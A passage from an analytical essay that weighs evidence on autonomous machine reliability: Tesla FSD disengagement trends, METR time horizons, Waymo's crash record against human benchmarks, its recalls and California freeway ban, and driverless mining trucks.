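Someone dies on US roads roughly once every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its operator would need 300 million miles without a death. After 100 million miles without a death, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would still be three times the average, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would have a 37% chance of getting that far. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 470 million miles. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) quotes a similar conclusion from the research organisation RAND, that proof would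 take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes billions.

A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would need nearly 14 years to cover 300 million miles. A commercial fleet can do it much faster. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months. But developers keep updating their software, so a clean record for an earlier version doesn't prove that the current one is safe.

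Developers can learn sooner from events that are more common than deaths, such as *disengagements*, when a human driver takes over from the automated system.

### Driving measured against coding

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used disengagements to compare driving with coding, mathematics contests, science questions, computer use and video. It relied mostly on existing benchmarks with published scores, but for driving it used reports from owners of Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner watches. The FSD Tracker website collects these reports through surveys and two apps. METR converted the reports into a time horizon in four steps.

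1. It took the average distance between disengagements for each software version, leaving out versions with few city or highway miles.
2. It adjusted the averages to equal amounts of city and highway driving.
3. It turned distance into time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways.
4. It multiplied the result by ln 2 to get the 50% horizon.

If a version averaged 160 miles between disengagements, for instance, 80 miles in the city would take 2 hours 40 minutes and 80 miles on the highway would take 1 hour 20 minutes. The mean time between failures would then be four hours, and the horizon about 2.8 hours.

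METR found that the time horizon for self-driving doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. On METR's own coding tasks, the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024.

Models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or web pages than for coding, but they grew at a similar rate. An ability can therefore start far behind and still improve quickly, although driving improved slowly on METR's figures. In one of the computer-use benchmarks, more than 75% of the failures its developers examined involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had made a correct plan.

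The growth rates are more useful here than the horizons. With a constant failure rate, doubling *M* doubles the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon and all others, so the growth rate of 0.6 doublings a year also applies at high reliability. The horizons alone are misleading. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the tracker showed about 340 miles between critical disengagements for the latest FSD version. On METR's assumptions about speed, that is a horizon of nearly six hours, more than double GPT-5's in coding, but a car that needs a human to take over about every 340 miles can't drive alone.

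Coding horizons shrink even faster at high reliability. METR fits its coding results with a curve on which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. That implies a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's current tasks can measure reliably, would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about that rate too.

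METR lists serious weaknesses in its driving result. Tesla owners choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so only where they expect it to drive well. Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data METR needed, so the trend describes only Tesla's system.

Driving was also the only domain where the data came from everyday use. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work, partly because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train for. Some of the difference between 20 months and four may therefore come from comparing everyday use with benchmarks. A fair comparison would need either a driving benchmark or a record of coding failures in real work.

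### What Tesla owners reported later

Tesla keeps its own disengagement data private, as Electrek has pointed out, so owners' reports are the main source. The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver took over for safety, for example to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. If the driver took over because the car chose the wrong lane, the disengagement is non-critical.

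Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the tracker's data up to mid-2026.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles only | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
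| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

Version 14.1 appears to be a great success followed by a collapse. Roth thinks the peak came from a few early-access testers whose drives went well by chance, and that wider use brought the figure down to its true level. That is plausible, although Roth calls the margin of error on the peak extremely wide, while the accompanying code puts it below 2%. Comparing 13.2 with 14.3 avoids the problem and still shows a fourfold improvement.

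Roth fits a trend to six versions and gets a doubling time of just under a year, shorter than METR's 20 months. But the dates are uncertain. Roth places version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, while Fortune reports that it came out in May 2025. If the later date is right, the tracker's average rose from 395 miles to 1,950 in about 13 months, a doubling time of less than six months. Yet two earlier versions, which Roth dates a year apart, both averaged about 208 miles, so the trend can look fast or slow depending on the starting version.

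An earlier gain in Tesla's highway driving, which Fortune (2025) reported on in January 2025, also seemed steep. It looked much more linear once observers left out software from before September 2024, when Tesla replaced hand-written highway rules with a neural network.

Averages also hide large differences between states. Roth's figures range from 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas to 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. Drivers now have a reason not to take over, because Tesla displays their streak of miles driven without a disengagement. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes owners who tolerate minor errors to keep their streaks. Some press the park button while moving, because it stops the car without ending the streak. Disengagements could therefore fall even if the software doesn't improve.

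Tesla does publish collision rates. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gave 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on, and by October 2026 the figure was 6.0 million, according to Tesla Mag. It rose only 18% while disengagements became several times rarer, probably because attentive drivers were already catching most of the system's errors. Tesla also counts collisions that other people cause, which better software can't always prevent. The collision rate measures the car and driver together, so it is weak evidence of how the car would perform alone.

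Companies that test automated cars in California have to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). For 2025, Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculated 19,234 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 60,682 for Amazon's Zoox and 646 for Nuro, down from 2,044 the year before. Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have chosen harder roads. Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements. The DMV doesn't design the reports for comparing companies, according to SCVNews' *Over 4M Test Miles Logged in State by Autonomous Vehicles*, and the reports exclude testing in simulation and in other states.

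### A thousandfold improvement

Going from one failure in a thousand miles to one in a million takes ten doublings. That would take about 17 years at METR's 20 months per doubling, or a little over three years at four months per doubling.

Either rate may not continue. The tracker's figures stayed flat for a time and then jumped, so an average over a few versions is a poor predictor of the next version's figure. The four-month rate comes from coding tasks at 50% success and may have little to do with what causes very rare failures.

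Progress could slow because failures become harder to find. Each time the failure rate halves, a fleet of the same size needs twice as long to collect the same number of failures to learn from. Larger fleets and better simulators counteract this. Updates can also introduce new faults. The share of drives with no disengagement fell from 83% to 65% with version 14.3. Roth attributes the drop mainly to a single build in which Tesla had rewritten part of the underlying software.

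### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led the AI side of self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled riding through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car around 2014. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. He explained the years of work that followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and "every single nine is a constant amount of work". He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

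If a team works at a steady pace, equal work per nine produces the same kind of exponential improvement as METR's trend, though the claim sounds pessimistic. A nine is a tenfold cut in failures, or 3.3 doublings, so at 20 months per doubling each nine takes five and a half years. Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years would mean 20 to 30 months each, which is at least twice as fast. But he wasn't sure of the number of nines and didn't specify what he was counting.

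His claim is discouraging because driving needs many more nines than the one achieved in the impressive demonstration. The average US driver has one serious collision per 660,000 miles, so 99.998% of 10-mile trips are free of one, which is nearly five nines. Matching a death rate of one per 100 million miles takes seven nines.

Karpathy bases the claim on experience and offers no measurements. Later nines of reliability might take more work than earlier ones, because the remaining failures are rarer and have less in common. He also argued that serious software has the same problem as cars, since one mistake could leak millions of people's personal records.

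### Could general reasoning fix many rare cases at once?

Patel challenged him, suggesting that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to cope with an unfamiliar scene, such as someone waving cars down a different road. Language models and vision-language models now supply these "for free", he said, so a developer who starts with one wouldn't have to train for each odd situation separately.

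Suppose a car fails in 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each kind comes up once in a million miles. The car then fails once every 1,000 miles. If engineers fix one kind a week, after a year the car fails once every 1,055 miles, and they need more than 17 years to remove 90% of the failures. A general ability that handled 90% of the situations would remove as many in one update.

Karpathy accepted that general models bring broader intelligence than a system built only for driving. But he doubted how much this would help without further work, because language models still make mistakes and have many gaps, and he didn't expect "magical generalization."

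Waymo's use of a vision-language model to interpret a police officer's hand signals is the clearest case of the approach Patel has in mind, but nobody outside the company knows how many failures it prevents. The simulator experiments are less encouraging because SimLingo's driving got worse more often than it improved when the model wrote out its reasoning. A model that fixes a thousand rare cases could also introduce new errors in common ones. These experiments tested systems that fail on a quarter or more of their routes, so they provide little evidence about failures that happen once in a million miles.

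Road works are a harder test. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after several failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo made corrections, but in November the state barred its driverless cars from all California freeways because they had again entered active construction zones. In one incident, three Waymos drove into the same closure on US 101. Waymo says its recent encounters with construction zones on that freeway caused no injuries or collisions.

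Anyone with ordinary common sense knows what a line of cones and a flashing sign mean, so if general reasoning were already handling rare cases in bulk, construction zones should have been among the first solved. Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses and into flooded streets, and the company responded with separate recalls and pauses. That looks more like Karpathy's march than Patel's shortcut. The evidence isn't decisive, because Waymo hasn't disclosed whether the vision-language model misread the closures, was too slow at freeway speed or had no part in the decision.

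Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, as the three in one closure did, whereas three human drivers probably would not. The failure-rate formula doesn't account for failures that come in groups like this, so a long clean record is less reassuring than the rule of three suggests.

Some rare cases don't depend on reasoning. Asked why Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., Elon Musk said the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). Any vision-language model can recognise a kitten in a clear photograph, but if the camera barely registers the animal, the model has nothing to reason about. A better sensor or a slower car would help more than better reasoning.

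General reasoning might still help a car recognise situations it can't handle, so that it can stop before it makes a dangerous mistake. But stopping can also be dangerous. Understanding AI describes how, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it safely. A fifth swerved around it into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

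## The evidence from driverless cars on public roads

Waymo's driverless taxis offer the fullest public record of a machine that already runs unattended, as premise 4 requires. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

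| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The approximate counts follow from the percentages that Waymo publishes. The 95% figure is based on only three crashes. With so few, the fleet's true crash rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate, so the real reduction might be as low as 85%. The 82% figure for injury crashes is much less uncertain.

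Waymo's advantage varies a lot between types of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The gap was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169. A car can avoid most intersection crashes by obeying the lights and watching every direction at once, but it can do less to prevent a distracted driver from hitting it from behind.

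### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The expected numbers depend on how Waymo estimates the human crash rate, which it does in four steps.

1. It takes police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has crashed once in 100 miles, although there was only one crash in 200 miles. Nationally, counting crashes gives 1.9 per million miles and counting crashed vehicles gives 3.3, so a critic who compares Waymo's cars with the lower figure makes them look much worse than they are.
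3. It adds injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo in effect divides the police figure by 0.68. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

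Without the third step, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% below it, compared with 82% when the step is included.

A comparison with an outside estimate shows that the fourth step makes a large difference in San Francisco. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, calculated injury crash rates for human drivers in four of the same areas directly from police records. Dividing their figures by 0.68 makes them comparable to Waymo's.

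| Injury crashes per million miles | IIHS, human drivers | The same, with unreported crashes added | Waymo's human benchmark | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two estimates. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the corrected IIHS rate. The IIHS rate covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo's taxis have driven mostly in the crowded city itself, so Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer. However, the 90% reduction calculated from that benchmark relies heavily on the weighting. Against the corrected IIHS rate, the reduction would be 64%.

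### An outside check

Waymo must tell federal regulators about scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. To account for this, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed minor crashes from Waymo's record instead of adding unreported ones to the human record. They read the description of every incident Waymo reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and two of the three had to agree.

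One study compared 64 of the 372 crashes that Waymo's driverless cars had on public roads with about 900,000 crash involvements by human drivers. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers on the same kinds of road. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, which is almost the same as Waymo's own figure, even though the two methods make quite different assumptions.

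Judging crashes from short and partly censored descriptions is subjective, but it would take many errors to overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes worth reporting, so the researchers would have had to misjudge nearly 140. The 64 they counted include 39 doubtful cases, without which the reduction would have been 88%. Seven of the 64 descriptions don't make clear whether anyone was hurt, but if someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 72%.

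Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin, where the difference was 3%. But Waymo's cars had driven only 555,000 miles there and had been in two crashes, neither of which injured anyone. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

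San Francisco's reduction was only 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain this, and including the wider region probably lowers the human rate too. The sample is too small to draw firm conclusions about rarer crashes. Waymo's cars collided with three cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but their true rate could have been from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

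The study is not wholly independent of Waymo. It used Waymo's mileage figures because no other source exists, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped to write a checklist for such studies with researchers from the company. It is also a preprint. These limitations give little reason to doubt the direction of the result, which IIHS president David Harkey stated cautiously. He said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

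### Average drivers, older cars and empty seats

Human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. A fleet could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues accept this, and say it is fair to compare the cars with both how people actually drive and how well they could drive. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for that kind of driving. It does compare its system with a model of an attentive driver in collision-avoidance tests, but those tests are a different kind of evidence from a record on the road.

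The average car is older than a Waymo and has fewer safety features, but this explains little of the difference in injury claims. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Because Waymo took part in the study, an analysis by an insurer that isn't Waymo's partner would be better evidence.

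Waymo's injury rate makes its driving look safer than it is, because some of its taxis have nobody inside to injure when they crash. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Empty cars can't explain the 68% reduction in all crashes, however, and Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

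Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. The Los Angeles Times describes three that involved a Waymo, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A difference between six and two or three could easily be due to chance, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison.

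Other critics accept the crash rates but doubt the benefit to cities. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and that people may take robotaxis instead of trains. The city totals are weak evidence either way, because Waymo drove only about one in 780 of the miles on the region's surface streets in 2024. The worry about trains is better founded than Waymo's answer, which is that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before its service caused more crashes overall. If a Waymo mile carries 18% of the injury risk of a human-driven mile, injuries rise whenever fewer than 18 in every 100 Waymo miles replace human driving, whatever the size of the fleet.

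### A good average with a bad spot

An average over all driving can't show that a system is acceptable in each situation, particularly when the system shifts risk from one group of people to another. Suppose Waymo's cars had caused ten more serious-injury crashes, all by driving into road workers. The total would be 13 instead of 3, and Waymo could still report 78% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but few people would think the fleet fit to drive past roadworks.

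California's regulators faced a milder version of this in 2026. Waymo had begun offering freeway rides in the state in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. It also reported that seven Waymo cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the Bay Area on 18 May. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, corrected its software and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

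The corrections did not prevent further incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate case, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

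The ban is consistent with the crash record, because Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets and would not have counted the eleven autumn incidents anyway, since none caused a collision. In Phoenix, federal data contained no crash connected with freeway construction, according to the news article *Data*, although cars had entered work zones six times. But eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the share of such incidents that end in a collision could still be as high as about a quarter, at the 95% upper limit.

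### Seeing the hazard and driving on

Waymo has recalled most or all of its fleet five times in a year. Such a recall usually means a software change or a new restriction, and the cars do not have to return to a workshop.

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 3,000 | Moved off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | Software update |
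| May 2026 | more than 3,000 | Slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop | Interim remedy |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones and drove on | Freeway pause and software corrections |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | No remedy yet at the time of the recall |

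In several of these cases the car had noticed the hazard. In the school-bus fault, cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus but then set off too soon, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross and only slowed down. For the construction zones, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

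Better cameras would not have prevented many of these errors, because the cars had detected the relevant object but given it the wrong weight. General AI ought to improve that kind of judgement, but engineers could also write specific rules. For example, a rule could make the car wait until a school bus's stop arm folds away, and that would be easier to test than a large model's understanding of school buses.

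The hand-signal recall raises more doubt about how much general AI helps. Waymo has used the example of a police officer directing traffic to explain how a vision-language model helps its cars. By the end of November it had recalled all of its cars over police hand signals, with no remedy ready. The model may still interpret most officers correctly, and the fault may lie in how the rest of the system uses its output. But this is the clearest case in which Waymo has said a general model contributes, and the problem remained unsolved in late 2026.

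Averages can also hide risks to children near schools. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The crash alone doesn't show whether the car drove worse than a careful person would have. That depends on how fast the car was going and when the child became visible.

### The people and limits around the software

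Waymo's record depends on more than a good driving model. Its cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company chooses which roads and weather they drive in. According to Waymo's safety page, none of the cities in the data gets much snow. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph. Teoh and colleagues lacked the mileage to calculate crash rates at each speed limit, so slower roads may explain some of the difference between Waymo and human drivers in how often they crash and how severe the crashes are.

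Waymo's taxis do not drive only in easy conditions. Of their crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that the taxis drive a good deal at night. Waymo also matches its human benchmark to the districts where it drives. This makes the comparison fairer, but if the roads there are easy, the result applies only to easy roads.

People also help the cars during trips, through *remote assistance*. When a car can't interpret its surroundings, it requests information from a person elsewhere, such as whether a lane is open, but it still controls its own steering and brakes. Waymo says an outside audit found that its assistance programme followed industry practice. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that a Waymo is "highly automated" rather than autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes.

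The number of assistants per car, a common measure of how much the cars depend on people, can mislead because it depends on how long each answer takes as well as how often cars ask for help. The average number of busy assistants is the number of cars on the road, times how often each one asks, times how long an answer takes. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. On average only 25 assistants are busy, or one for every 120 cars, yet every car relies on a person once an hour. Waymo doesn't say on its safety page how many assistants it employs or how often cars call them. We would need both figures to compare the system with a driver who needs no help.

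The federal crash database doesn't show how much remote assistants contribute, either. It has a single category for people who steer a car remotely and people who only answer queries from its software. Waymo uses remote assistants, but the operator field was "none" for every driverless Waymo crash in the IIHS study. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, listed a remote person for all of its own. The crash rate therefore describes Waymo's cars and their assistants together.

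A small team could also struggle if many cars need help at once, for example when traffic lights fail across a city. CBS News reports that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco but doesn't say why.

### Regulators and the operating domain

The freeway ban removed only one part of Waymo's operating domain, and the cars kept carrying passengers on surface streets. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A regulator can hardly restrict human drivers in this way, because their licences cover every kind of road.

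California had prepared for such cases in April 2026, when it made what California Assembly (2026) calls the most significant changes to its rules since driverless testing began there in 2018. Driverless cars must now leave a declared emergency zone and stay out until the incident ends, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require more data and allow driverless lorries. If companies have to report more about assistance, outsiders may eventually be able to separate the software's performance from that of the people helping it.

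Regulatory approval can also widen the domain in which driverless cars operate. Waymo needed permission from two state agencies before it could carry passengers in San Diego, and Zoox needed a federal exemption for its purpose-built vehicle before it could charge for rides in Las Vegas. The number of cities with robotaxis therefore depends partly on what regulators allow, which makes it a poor measure of what the software could do.

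### Growth, and the companies without a record

Waymo gave 10,000 paid rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The number doubled about every five months. At that pace, eWeek wrote, Waymo might reach a million a week by early 2026. In November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, so the next doubling took at most 19 months.

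Waymo's driverless cars covered about 9 million miles in 2023, 40 million in 2024, and 50 million between April and June 2026 alone. The company now serves 15 metropolitan areas, though it had offered freeway rides in only a few of them, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose as its cars drove more, from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 in 2026 by early October. The Waymo was standing still in 82 of those 186 crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) says that the rate per million miles is falling. Part of that decline may come from a change in reporting rules, because federal regulators stopped requiring reports of the most minor damage in June 2025. Rates of crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags are more reliable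 for comparisons over time, since companies still have to report those.

Waymo was the only robotaxi company in the IIHS study that published enough mileage to calculate a crash rate, so Tesla's service is hard to judge. Tesla runs the service in Austin, where it recently extended its hours from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Federal regulators opened an investigation into its Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched there. The limited hours may only reflect caution, and an investigation doesn't establish fault, but neither is a reason to assume that Tesla's cars match Waymo's record.

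One company's results can't represent the whole technology. Cruise and Waymo could draw on the same published AI research, but only Waymo still runs driverless taxis. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In the IIHS study, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police, nearly all of them in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, its crash rate can't be compared with Waymo's.

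### How much of this is due to general AI?

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. A 2017 IIHS study had already found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers for the Google project that became Waymo, though those cars had test drivers in them. Today's general-purpose models therefore can't explain why the cars initially crashed less often than people. Older advances in machine learning may explain much of the difference, since the cars depend on neural networks to recognise what their sensors detect.

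Waymo's advantage in injury crashes has not grown as general models have improved. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes when its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week. Waymo (2026) gave the same figure for more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, and it had not changed by June. These are running totals, which respond slowly to change, but more than four-fifths of the 271 million miles date from 2025 or later, so a sharp improvement over that period should have raised the figure.

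Software can improve while the crash rate stays constant if the driving gets harder. Waymo added Atlanta and expanded its other service areas during this time. Its software may have had to improve just to keep the rate steady, and general AI may have contributed through better network designs, simulated practice or the vision-language model. Waymo's scaling study makes the first of these plausible but doesn't show how many crashes any of them prevented.

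Much of the safety benefit also comes from behavior that needs little intelligence. Waymo's cars have no human driver who might drink, text or fall asleep, and Waymo designs them to obey speed limits. This fits the 96% reduction at intersections, where one inattentive driver can cause a serious crash. People know they should stop at a red light, but they crash because they sometimes fail to. A computer with good sensors can stop more consistently without understanding the world any better than they do.

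The remaining failures involve closed lanes, school buses, floods and police officers. In each case the car has to work out how to respond to an unusual scene, and this is where better general AI could help most. So far, Waymo has dealt with these cases by updating its software and keeping its cars off certain roads.

The record therefore supports half of premise 4. A machine can run unattended with fewer crashes than human drivers, at least on mapped surface streets with people on call to help. The other half, that gains in general AI make it reliable enough to do so, remains unproven. To test it, Waymo would have to publish how often its cars fail or need help when the vision-language model is switched off, compared with when it is on, using the same roads and sensors. It could run most of that comparison in simulation. It could also publish how many months of mapping and testing each new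 city takes. If general AI helps mainly by making expansion easier, that number should fall even if the crash rate stays the same.

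## Automated machines in mines, farms, construction and the air

Driverless taxis are an atypical example of unattended machines, and others came earlier. Driverless trucks were hauling ore in Western Australia in 2008, a year before Google began the project that became Waymo. Several machines ran unattended before general AI models existed, so gains in those models can't explain how these machines came to run alone.

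| Machine | Operating domain | First unattended use | What people do now | Part played by general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine haul truck | Private haul roads | 2008 | Plan the work, watch the fleet, maintain it | None at the start |
| Ore train | A private railway | 2017 trial, 2018 deliveries | Set routes and monitor from a distant office | None known |
| Farm tractor | A mapped field | 2022 | Bring it to the field, set the job, watch by phone | None known; a trained vision network spots obstacles |
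| Motorway lorry | Chosen routes in suitable weather | 2025 in regular service | Load, inspect and assist, sometimes ride along | Borrowed methods |
| Small aircraft | Emergency landing at a suitable airport | Certified 2020, first real emergency 2025 | Fly the aircraft until the emergency | None known |
| Excavator | An assigned part of a building site | By 2026 | Set the plan, do the other work on site | Borrowed methods |
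| Racing drone | A known course of gates | 2016, in competition | Prepare, calibrate and repair it | None at the controls; one team used a general vision model in training |

### Trucks and trains on private ground

A haul truck carries rock from a digger to a crusher or dump and drives back empty, on roads that the mine built and controls. Satellite positioning gives a driverless truck its location and a central computer assigns its route, so it doesn't need to work out where the road is. The computer also keeps other trucks off the stretch of road it has assigned. Vehicles with drivers carry transmitters that report where they are. The driverless truck has sensors to detect obstacles, and it usually stops when they detect one.

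Komatsu first put its self-driving haul truck system to commercial use at Rio Tinto's mines in Western Australia's Pilbara region, according to Charles Pitts in the trade publication Skillings. Caterpillar followed in 2013. Caterpillar's *Milestone* later reported that the company's trucks had driven nearly 200 million km (124 million miles), a distance Waymo's taxis didn't reach until 2025. The distances are a poor measure of relative skill because haul trucks don't have to deal with cyclists at junctions.

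The research firm GlobalData counted 2,090 driverless haul trucks in China, 1,024 in Australia, 344 in Canada and 208 in Chile for July 2025, according to Mining Technology. China had 562 a year earlier. One Chinese coal mine alone had 420 of the trucks, so a few large orders can change the national total substantially, and the increase does not necessarily show a breakthrough.

The best-known measured gain comes from Rio Tinto, whose driverless trucks worked about 700 more hours a year than ordinary ones, at 15% lower cost, in an earlier assessment. Skillings warns that these figures are historical and site-specific. A driverless truck doesn't stop for meals or shift changes, so much of the gain, which comes to nearly two extra hours a day, may come from avoiding these stops rather than from better driving. Pitts also reports no "system-related" injuries with Komatsu's trucks since 2008,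 which is encouraging, but the count depends on who decides whether the system caused an injury.

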